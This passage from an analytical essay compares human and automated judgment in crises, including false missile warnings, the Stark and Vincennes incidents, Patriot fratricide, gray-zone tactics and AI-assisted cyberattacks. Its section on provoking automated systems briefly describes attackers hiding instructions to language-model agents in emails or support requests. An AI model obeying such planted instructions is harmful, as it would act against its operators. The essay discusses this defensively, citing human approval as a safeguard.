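Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, said that Captain Valentin Savitsky shouted that they would "blast them now" (Mozgovoi, 2002, *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*). According to Orlov, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the political officer and the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

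Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the danger arose after Savitsky's submarine had surfaced. In his version, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky was on the conning tower when the Americans acted so aggressively that he thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and nobody passed the order to the torpedo officer.

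Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he mentioned neither his own role nor any threat to use the nuclear torpedo. He described searchlights, aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and more than 300 cannon shells. He said it took a couple of minutes to see that the aircraft were firing past the submarine. If the captain had dived on instinct before then, nobody below would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at the submarine.

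The captain, who was cut off from his superiors, probably thought briefly that he was at war, and an officer with a clearer view corrected him. The testimony supports this narrower account better than the popular claim, which Leys repeats, that Arkhipov vetoed a launch that needed his consent. Nobody has established how close the crew came to firing the torpedo, which would have stayed in its tube unless they acted.

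### False missile warnings from 1979 to 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. As designed, the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memorandum to President Carter in the National Security Archive's *False Alarm*. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Missile crews went on high alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, the Union of Concerned Scientists reports. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation.

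Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, gave a more dramatic account in his memoirs, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call him, the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and accounts differ on the time of day.

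Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The Archive calls that a distortion, because software simulating an attack had moved from a test into the live display and nobody could explain how. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

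That site could not have prevented the next false warnings, which had a different cause. NORAD's computers constantly sent routine messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip, worth 46 cents, began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and did so again when the fault recurred three days later. Each time, commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

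Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alerts, but said that the people reading the sensor data would prevent any irreversible step. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, was less confident. He pointed out that a political crisis or a Soviet missile test at the wrong moment could have made the same people more willing to believe the warning.

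The Soviet Union received a false warning of missile attack during a crisis in 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and ground radars could not confirm or rule out an attack until later. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellite's sensors had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

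Petrov later said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. In the previous section's terms, he had a low prior and doubted the likelihood ratio. He also told interviewers that he had been far from certain the alarm was false. The evidence comes mainly from his recollections and those of a retired general. The Russian government has since argued that no single officer could have started a nuclear war, because the leadership required confirmation from several systems. Petrov's report made a mistake less likely, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

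### The Stark and the Vincennes

Two American warships made opposite mistakes in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. Iran and Iraq were at war and both attacked shipping, while the United States was officially neutral.

#### The Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 of its crew. The ship never fired a weapon. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with its opinions blacked out, gives a timeline:

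- 20:58: the *Stark*'s radar picks up the fighter, which the crew already know is Iraqi.
- 21:03: an operator asks to send a radio warning. The officer in charge answers, "No, wait".
- 21:05: the fighter turns towards the ship, and nobody in the control room notices.
- 21:07: the fighter launches its first missile.
- 21:08: the ship sends its first warning, and the fighter launches again.
- 21:09: both missiles hit.

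The crew had little reason to think they were at war. They had been briefed that a deliberate attack on an American ship was unlikely, though an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. Iraq was close to being an ally, and its aircraft flew over American warships every day, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The officer in charge assumed that this aircraft would fly past too.

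Several people and machines could have made up for his mistake. The captain had gone to his cabin, and the second-in-command was in the control room on other business and did not ask what was happening. An electronic warfare operator had switched off the sound of the missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily. The ship's automatic anti-missile gun was on standby, and the man assigned to it had left the room. The captain thought the ship's state of readiness was "yellow", while three of the watch thought it was "white".

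The rules already allowed a ship to act before it was hit, stating that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". Three days earlier, an Iraqi fighter had come within 39 miles of another American ship, the *Coontz*, but never turned towards it. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear and put a missile on the launcher.

The Iraqi pilot also made a mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), he believed the *Stark* was inside a zone that Iran had closed to foreign ships, where Iraq treated every vessel as hostile. American tracking data put the frigate 10 to 15 nautical miles outside the zone.

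#### The Vincennes

After the attack, the US revised its rules of engagement in the Gulf to stress that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the event from the ship's data tapes.

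The United States and Iran had not declared war, but the *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off. The flight left 27 minutes late from an airport that Iran's air force also used, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the holiday weekend.

The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and sending only a civilian identification code. However, one operator briefly saw a code that Iranian F-14s used, probably because he had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it could pick up another aircraft. Someone then typed "F-14" onto the large display the captain was watching.

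In the last minute or two, crew members reported that the aircraft was diving towards them. Several later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet and a speed of about 445 knots, but the tapes show that it was above 12,000 feet and climbing, at about 380 knots. The officer advising the captain could have checked their reports on his console, but he told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues. A Navy medical team suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress reject information that does not fit the situation they expect.

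A mix-up of track numbers may also have contributed. The crew had first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then as 4131. When they were deciding whether to fire, 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds. The similar speeds are consistent with a mix-up, but nobody has shown that the captain acted on the wrong track.

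There were chances to correct the error. An officer stood up and reported a "possible" commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published schedule but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight had left late. On a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, two crewmen recognised a civilian flight and the captain judged it no threat, but that view did not reach the *Vincennes*. The airliner did not answer the warnings. Some were sent on a military frequency, and the investigation found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

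Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire when it was 20 nautical miles away, but waited because it was giving off no radar signals. The aircraft would have flown past if he had kept waiting.

#### How one correction can prepare the next error

Both reports leave room for a link between the two disasters. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, traced the revised rules to the *Stark*, and the investigators listed the memory of it among the pressures on Rogers. The *Stark* had made missing an attack seem much worse than a false alarm, which lowers the probability of attack needed to justify firing. But the revised rules did little to help crews tell an airliner from a fighter, and they addressed permission to fire, which the *Stark* already had. Its crew had failed to notice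 the fighter turn towards the ship and had left their defences unready.

The new caution had already put an airliner at risk. On 8 June 1988 a US warship near Dubai challenged a British Airways flight, whose pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner. A crew relying on a month of American records could also have misjudged who was in the air. Over the month they covered, US ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, but at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single regional control centre in one week that July.

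The rules alone can't explain the second disaster, because the *Sides* was in the same strait at the same time and reached the right conclusion. Crowe maintained that Rogers had acted reasonably and that Iran bore most of the blame, but Crowe was on the side that fired, and he did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters at the time.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 about three minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in revenge for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Iran's air-defence crews expected retaliation, but the government had left Tehran's airport open.

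Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that soldiers had not realigned the launcher after moving it. Its reading of the aircraft's direction was off by more than 100 degrees, which made the airliner appear to be approaching Tehran. The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He was not allowed to fire without approval, but he fired two missiles about half a minute apart. An Iranian general said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

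As with the *Vincennes*, the main account comes from the government responsible for the shootdown. Iran had denied it for three days. A Canadian government team found no evidence that Iran had planned it, but concluded that one operator's errors could not explain it. The team blamed the senior officials who had put missile units on high alert around a working airport without managing the danger to aircraft.

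### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air and missile defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Everyone involved knew they were at war, so uncertainty about that can't explain either shootdown.

In the first case, the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the software's definition of such missiles was too broad, that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and that the battery lacked its own link to headquarters, which could have provided a wider picture of the airspace. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, trusted the software's classification and fired in self-defence.

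In the second case, the software reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, recounts in *Army of None* that a commander ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode. The order therefore caused it to fire at once.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for a heavy missile attack and did not suit the conditions in Iraq. Iraq fired few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone eventually. The base-rate problem from the previous section therefore also applies in a declared war when most of the objects in the sky are friendly.

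### Automation bias and its opposite

The decision to fire on the Tornado is a standard example of automation bias, in which people can follow a computer's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students performed a simulated flying task with ordinary instruments that were always accurate. Students without a computer aid noticed 97 per cent of the events they were supposed to catch, while those with an aid noticed only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to flag them.

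Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew nothing tended to be slightly wary. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make them more likely to trust AI too much.

The data tapes do not support the common use of the *Vincennes* as another example. Aegis had the right altitude, but the crew believed one another instead. The display contributed mainly by making a human guess look like a measurement. Once someone had typed "F-14", everyone who looked up saw the label beside the radar track, with nothing to show that it came from a single doubtful reading.

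The operator on the *Stark* had silenced an alarm because it had been wrong too often, as Axelsson's work on intrusion detection would predict. That distrust removed a chance to prevent an error, although Petrov's distrust of his own equipment had helped prevent one. Telling crews to trust machines less, or more, would therefore have helped in some of these cases and done harm in others.

### Whether an automated response would have done better

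In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) argues for relying more on automated defence. She imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea whose Aegis system could defend it automatically. Because it is peacetime, the captain requires an operator's permission first, and supersonic missiles sink the ship before anyone can respond. Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgment assume there is time for it, and that people make more mistakes when peace and war are hard to tell apart. She thinks machines could defend ships better and spare more civilians, if people had good reason to trust them.

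Leys also thinks autonomous weapons, under the right rules, could make unlawful attacks and accidental escalation less likely. But he opens with B-59 and asks what would have happened if a computer chip had made the decision. The answer depends on what the machine could measure and what its rules required.

| Case | Time available | If nobody had acted | Likely effect of an automated response |
|---|---|---|---|
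| B-59 | A couple of minutes on the tower | No launch | Worse, if the rule treated nearby fire as an attack |
| NORAD, 1979 | About six minutes | No retaliation | Much worse if it trusted the display; harmless if it required sensor data |
| Petrov | A few minutes | The warning might have gone up uncorrected | Worse if satellites alone were enough |
| *Stark* | Two minutes from the first launch | 37 deaths, as happened | Probably better |
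| *Vincennes* | Under four minutes | The airliner flies past | Better measurements, but perhaps the same decision |
| Flight 752 | Seconds, by Iran's account | The airliner flies past | Better if the launcher had locked without approval; otherwise no better |
| Patriot, 2003 | About a minute for the Tornado | Both aircraft fly past | Automation was already part of the cause |

The *Stark* is the strongest case for automation. Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. An anti-missile gun in automatic mode would have fired only at the missiles, so nobody would have had to decide whether Iraq was hostile. The gun might still have failed, since its calibration was overdue and the missiles came in near the edge of its field of fire. A system that automatically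 shot at approaching Iraqi aircraft would have been far more dangerous, because Iraq had flown about 330 anti-shipping missions in nine months without attacking an American ship.

The *Vincennes* investigators wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the data from his combat system, he "might not have engaged". That data did not show the dive that crew members mistakenly reported. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and the crew had entered the track as "unknown-assumed enemy" as soon as it left the coast. Crowe thought that Rogers would have been obliged to treat it as a threat even without the F-14 report, since it was closing on the ship, had come from a military airfield and did not answer. An automated system with a firing rule based on that reasoning would have shot down the airliner even with accurate data.

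A machine on B-59 would not have suffered from heat, exhaustion or dazzling searchlights. It could have measured the explosions and compared them with known practice charges, but those would probably not have included grenades in cardboard tubes. It would also have had no better contact with Moscow than Savitsky did. The launcher near Tehran would likewise have passed its alignment error to any software that relied on it. Software could have helped there in a simpler way, by blocking any launch until approval arrived.

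### What several cases support

These cases can show how errors happen, but not how often. They are famous because people died or because someone later told a good story, and crews who correctly ignored an alarm or correctly fired rarely appear in histories. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart, who reviewed the American warning system in 1980, counted 147 false indications in eighteen months serious enough for officials to evaluate as possible attacks. Only four raised the alert level of US forces. None of the false warnings in these cases led to nuclear war, so the sample would make human judgment look reliable even if luck were much of the reason war was avoided.

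With that caution, three patterns appear in enough cases to be useful. A later section turns them into rules.

Independent information corrected more errors than a second opinion based on the same source. Satellite and radar data showed that NORAD's warnings were false, and Arkhipov could see what the Americans were doing. The launcher near Tehran and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado both had poor communications with anyone who could have supplied such information. On the *Vincennes*, three other people supported the report of a descending aircraft, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

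Crews also tended to interpret ambiguous signals to fit what they already believed about the conflict. On the *Stark* they expected an ordinary flight, while on the *Vincennes* and near Tehran they expected an attack. Those beliefs were reasonable, since Iraqi aircraft usually flew past and Iran had good reason to fear retaliation. But the crews were wrong to use a belief about the wider conflict in place of evidence about one aircraft.

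Finally, people treated silence as a sign of hostility when it had innocent explanations. The Iranian airliner's crew did not answer, the Tornado's transponder sent no reply, and B-59's crew heard nothing from Moscow. Airline pilots may not realise that a warning is meant for them, transponders break, and a submerged submarine often can't receive radio messages. Silence is strong evidence of an attack only if a friendly or neutral party would almost certainly have answered.

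## Allowing for an opponent who exploits the rules or has automated its own

Most of those crews misread faults, accidents or ordinary flights. An opponent who knows a defender's rules can cause such misreadings on purpose, or do harm without meeting the conditions for a response. If the opponent has also automated its forces, the two systems can react to each other before anyone on either side knows what started the exchange.

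### Gaining ground without a war

*Ambiguous Approach* (Lazovic, 2020) describes two methods states use short of open war. In salami-slicing, which the strategist Thomas Schelling analysed in the 1960s, a state makes a move too small or too vague to cross the other side's threshold, and if nobody reacts it makes another. In a limited fait accompli, a state takes something quickly, and the victim must accept the loss or escalate to reverse it. *Deterring Maritime Gray Zone Aggression Ethically with Emerging Technologies* (Ang, 2019) notes that aggressors can go after things that matter relatively little to the defender, and that defenders often do nothing because they fear escalation.

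China has used both methods in the South China Sea. In 2012 its ships stopped the Philippines from arresting Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal. When the Philippine ships left, the Chinese ships stayed and took control of access to the shoal. From late 2013 China built about 13 square kilometres of land on disputed reefs, and later added runways and missiles. Much of the daily pressure comes from its coast guard and fishing boats that carry a maritime militia. Ang explains that a state can benefit from a militia's aggression while denying responsibility for it, and that stronger navies hesitate to use force against such boats.

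Damage to Baltic cables is harder to interpret as a campaign. Ships damaged, or probably damaged, a gas pipeline and cables in October 2023, two data cables in November 2024, and a power cable and four data cables that December. The *Vezhen* and *Fitburg* cases followed. All of these ships had civilian crews, and crews sometimes drag anchors by mistake. The cable industry counts 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, most of them caused by fishing and anchoring.

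On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. NATO jets shot down a few of them. Most of the drones investigators found were cheap plywood and foam decoys without explosives, and the worst damage to a house probably came from a missile fired by a Polish fighter. Poland called the incursion deliberate, Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, and President Trump suggested it could have been a mistake. Whatever the intention, Russia had a chance to learn how quickly the jets arrived and how many expensive missiles NATO would fire at decoys.

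A state can also stay below a military threshold by committing an ordinary crime. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and within days the FBI blamed North Korea. A UN panel had earlier investigated suspected North Korean thefts worth about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023, which reportedly helped pay for the country's weapons programmes. These thefts cause no physical damage and look much like thefts by ordinary criminals.

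Governments often act through people they can disown. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes hackers who worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the security ministry and the army. The group built its own scanning platform and relay network and operated from 2018 until June 2026. Russia has inspired informal "hacktivist" groups that disrupt services in NATO countries, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks*.

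Proxies have sometimes made confrontations safer. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that deniability and loose control once gave patrons room to restrain their proxies, and that autonomous systems and shorter decision times are eroding both. For example, a patron would find it hard to deny involvement if its proxy's drones depended on the patron's software and targeting data. The paper lists the South China Sea among the places where a local clash could draw in great powers.

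### Easier permission to shoot down drones

After the incursion into Poland, several European governments moved to loosen their peacetime rules. On 23 September 2025 Lithuania's parliament authorised the army to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. Two days later Romania's defence council approved procedures for applying a similar law passed earlier that year. In October Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down, and Britain announced plans to give troops that power near military bases. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country would shoot down objects that clearly violated its territory but would think twice when the situation was less clear.

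A rule like Lithuania's depends on position, which radar can usually determine, instead of a judgement about intent. That makes it much easier to automate. But an opponent who knows the rule can draw fire with a cheap decoy, and a stray Ukrainian drone meets the condition as easily as a Russian one.

Pilots have not treated the new permission as an instruction. A machine that followed only the written condition would have fired in two cases where people held fire. On 13 September 2025 Romanian pilots had clearance to shoot down a Russian drone but held fire because of the risk to people below. In November 2026 the Polish military held fire over its own territory when the drone it was tracking turned away.

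### Staying just below the trigger

Attackers can often avoid setting off an automated trigger more easily than they can avoid alarming a person, because the trigger responds the same way every time. Suppose the power company's agent isolates a network segment after 20 failed logins in an hour. An attacker who makes 19 attempts, waits an hour and starts again will never set it off.

Keeping the trigger threshold secret helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can find a fixed threshold by probing. If there are 64 possible settings, six probes are enough, since each can rule out half of those left. A probe that crosses the threshold sets off a response, but if the system only blocks the attacker's address, the attacker can rent another.

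An opponent can also change what counts as normal. Suppose a monitor relearns the usual level of hostile traffic each month and raises an alarm only at a jump of 20 per cent. An opponent who adds 10 per cent a month can triple the traffic in a year without setting it off. People adapt in a similar way. In meetings across Taiwan in July 2026, Lee kept hearing that government networks had logged 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day in 2024, and nobody seemed alarmed. The daily average rose to 2.63 million in 2025.

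### Provoking a response against the wrong target

Other opponents want the system to respond. They may hope to make it cut off something its owner needs, hurt a bystander, use up missiles, or give them an excuse to retaliate.

Some network traffic can carry a false return address. If the power company's agent blocks every address that appears to attack it, an attacker can forge the grid operator's address, and the agent will cut the company off from the grid operator's messages. Blocking addresses from an outdated list can do similar harm. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists addresses that attackers have used but advises organisations to check them before blocking, because a cloud company may have reassigned them to harmless services.

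A counterattack can hit the wrong country. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group they linked to Russia, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them against its own targets. A system that traced one of those intrusions to an Iranian server and disabled that server would have attacked Iran in response to a Russian operation.

Someone can mislead a monitoring agent by falsifying the data it reads. In June 2021 public ship-tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships tied up in Odesa. An agent that read only the tracking data would have reported a naval provocation that never took place. If an agent is built on a language model, an attacker can also hide instructions to it in an email or a customer's support request. The FBI therefore recommends requiring a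 person's approval before any internal system that reads untrusted outside material changes records or settings.

Provocation can also prepare the way for a quieter attack. If an opponent sets off false alarms every night for a month, the operators will be tempted to raise the trigger threshold or silence the alarm, as the operator on the *Stark* had done. A higher threshold lets the opponent do more without setting off the alarm, but lowering it again would make the system easier to provoke.

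### What the remedies cost

Counting incidents together is the most direct answer to salami-slicing. Suppose a stretch of sea has an average of two accidental cable faults each winter, and officials order extra patrols and inspections if the total reaches five. If the accidents are independent, they alone will reach that trigger in about 5 per cent of winters. If an opponent also cuts two cables, the total will reach five in about 32 per cent of winters. Lowering the trigger to four raises that figure to 59 per cent, but accidents alone will then set off the extra patrols and inspections in about 14 per cent of winters.

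Storms would make matters worse by causing several accidents at once. An opponent can also wait for a seasonal count to reset in spring, which is a reason to count over the last twelve months instead. With error rates like these, a running total can justify more patrols but would be a poor reason to fire on a ship. Whether small attacks together legally amount to an armed attack is a separate dispute.

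Lazovic describes strategic ambiguity, as in American policy on Taiwan, as a way to deter an opponent who can't be sure of the consequences of a miscalculation. But he also cites Schelling's point that ambiguous commitments invite salami-slicing, because the aggressor can keep testing whether the defender is serious. Ambiguity probably works better when the possible penalty is very large and the defender hasn't already let several smaller acts pass. Keeping a system's settings secret also means that an opponent can't avoid a line it doesn't know about, and the response may surprise allies.

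A randomly changing trigger defeats the six-probe search. If the system always responds at 10 units of harm and the opponent knows this, the opponent can safely do almost 10. Suppose instead that the system picks a new trigger each time, anywhere from 4 to 10 with equal probability. The opponent gains one unit for each unit of harm it does, but a response cancels that gain and makes it lose another 20 units. An act doing 6 units of harm then has a one-in-three chance of drawing a response, so the opponent's expected gain is 4 and its expected loss is about 6.7, a net loss of about 2.7. Its best choice is to stop at 4 units of harm.

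The drawback is that the defender responds to more accidents of moderate size. The response also has to be lawful and sensible even at the lowest setting, since choosing the setting at random doesn't make a minor incident serious. Blocking traffic easily meets that condition, but firing a missile rarely would.

The system could instead vary its response to what it detects. It might block one intruder, lead the next into a decoy network and quietly watch a third, so that the attacker learns less from each attempt. This variation gives engineers more combinations to test. If the attacker is another state, its government may also mistake a randomly chosen, unusually strong response for a deliberate message.

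Ang reports that several scholars want the United States to do the opposite and state its commitments more clearly. Public red lines reduce the risk that an opponent will cross one by accident, but they also show it how far it can go. In May 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., said that a wilful act that killed a Filipino would be very close to an act of war. Seventeen days later, Chinese coast guards with knives and axes confronted Philippine sailors at Second Thomas Shoal, and one sailor lost a thumb. The Philippine government did not call it an armed attack. Nobody outside China can say whether the coast guards had the president's line in mind, but they did not cross it. Red lines also create a problem for a government that fails to act when one is crossed, as the United States found in 2013 after Syria used chemical weapons.

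For most automated defences, it makes sense to publish what kinds of act will bring a serious response and to keep the detector's settings secret. An opponent needs to know that sabotaging a heating plant will have consequences, but not how many failed logins will alert the engineer.

### The border robots

The best-known illustration of two automated systems colliding comes from a post on the *New York Times*'s At War blog, which Deeks (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, quotes in full. Estonian and Russian patrols meet on their snowy border. Each has a tracked robot with a machine gun and an optical system that can identify people and vehicles as threats. Events then run as follows:

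1. An Estonian soldier trips on uneven ground, and his rifle goes off.
2. The Russian robot records the gunshots, interprets them as an attack and selects a response.
3. Less than a second later, both robots have turned their guns on the people and opened fire.
4. About a dozen soldiers lie dead or injured, and each country can blame the other.

The decisive mistake came at the second step. The robot's sensors correctly recorded gunfire from an armed foreign soldier a short distance away. But accidental gunfire can sound the same as an attack, and the robot's rules evidently did not require further evidence, such as aimed fire or a second soldier shooting. The soldier knew he had tripped, and someone on the Russian side may have seen him fall, so either could have explained the gunfire. The shooting began in less than a second, before anyone could shout a question and get an answer, which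 would have taken a few seconds.

The story doesn't explain why the Estonian robot fired. The most likely reason is that it detected the Russian robot turning or shooting. If so, it correctly recognised an attack, and making it more accurate would not have saved anyone. Even with an excellent robot, the Estonian army could have lost its patrol because of a rule written in Russia.

Frightened human soldiers might have shot back too. But people usually hesitate, shout or take cover, and they don't all respond in the same tenth of a second, which gives someone a chance to stop the exchange. A designer could build some delay into the robot, for example by having it move in front of its own soldiers and hold fire until it detects a second burst. But if the first shots came from a real ambush, several soldiers in the patrol could be dead before the robot fired back.

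The case is invented, and its author chose the rules that make it go wrong. It shows that such a sequence is possible, but not how likely it is.

### How replies can grow

Two systems can also escalate gradually, without an accident to start them off. A harmless example appeared on Amazon in 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a textbook about flies on sale for more than a million dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Each rule was reasonable for a shop competing with people, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent in each round, and one copy reached $23.7 million before anybody stepped in.

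The same multiplication applies to an exchange of cyberattacks or fire. If each side answers with 10 per cent more force than it received, perhaps because its sensors overestimate the damage, the forty-ninth reply is more than a hundred times as strong as the original act. At one reply a second, this takes less than a minute. If each reply is 10 per cent weaker than the last, the exchange fades. One side can therefore stop the growth by answering weakly enough, even if the other side's rules stay the same, though it has to return less harm than it receives.

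Analysts call the extreme version a "flash war", a risk that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes. The term alludes to sudden stock market crashes in which trading programs react to one another. No institution can halt two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

### What RAND's wargame found

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame in which human players could use AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. Doing so makes a threat more believable because the player gives up some of the ability to stop it, but it also leaves the opponent less time to react to the signal.

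The researchers thought machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. A pilot who sees a rival turn away and lower a weapon may read this as such a signal, but software will do so only if its designers anticipated that gesture.

This was one exploratory game, played years before today's AI agents existed, so it can't show how often such escalation would occur. Its players also had little experience with the systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that people may become less prone to automation bias as they learn more about AI, so practice could reduce some of the danger. The next section covers more recent exercises that used language models as players.

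### Whether losing a machine calms a crisis

Machines may also make retaliation less likely, because no crew dies when one is lost. In wargames published in 2022, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave national-security professionals similar crises but varied whether the aircraft they lost had a crew. Those who lost a drone tended to respond with more restraint. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States did not retaliate with force in 2023 either, when a Russian fighter struck one of its drones over the Black Sea and the drone crashed.

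This is good evidence that losing an uncrewed craft is easier to tolerate, but that tolerance can encourage more confrontations. Lin-Greenberg's players were also more willing to send drones in the first place. Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, explains that uncrewed vessels suit gray-zone activity because they are stealthy, relatively cheap and expendable. She warns that a low-stakes provocation could still escalate if one side misjudges how far the other is willing to go in response. If, for example, removing the crew halved the chance that an incident escalates but tripled the number of incidents, the expected number of escalations would rise by half.

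RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits this argument, since an opponent knows that killing people is more likely to bring retaliation than destroying machines. The calming effect also depends on who gets hurt. For example, the border robots had no crews, but they shot people.

For the weapon near the Baltic border, this is a reason to let uncrewed equipment take more risk than a patrol would. If a hostile drone approaches only another drone, the weapon's owner can risk losing its own drone while finding out what is happening, but waiting may get people killed if the hostile drone is approaching a barracks.

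### Finding state attacks among criminal ones

In autumn 2026 a rise in AI-assisted crime made hostile states harder to identify. Much of it involved Artex, a free tool that an engineer in China released in August for testing networks. It directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in with little human help. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The engineer removed the tool in October after criminals misused it, but copies kept spreading.

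The British authorities recognised the rise in cyberattacks only after it had begun. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had not yet seen attacks grow in line with the number of newly found software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said there had been "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It found attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

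Criminals and governments now use the same tool, Artex. Microsoft linked it to Chinese state-backed hackers who attacked the software company ConnectWise. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) ties Artex to spying by another group. But when someone used it to break into South Korean financial institutions, CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker and probably after money, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reports that this campaign exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. A defender who finds Artex on a network has therefore learned very little about whether a government sent it.

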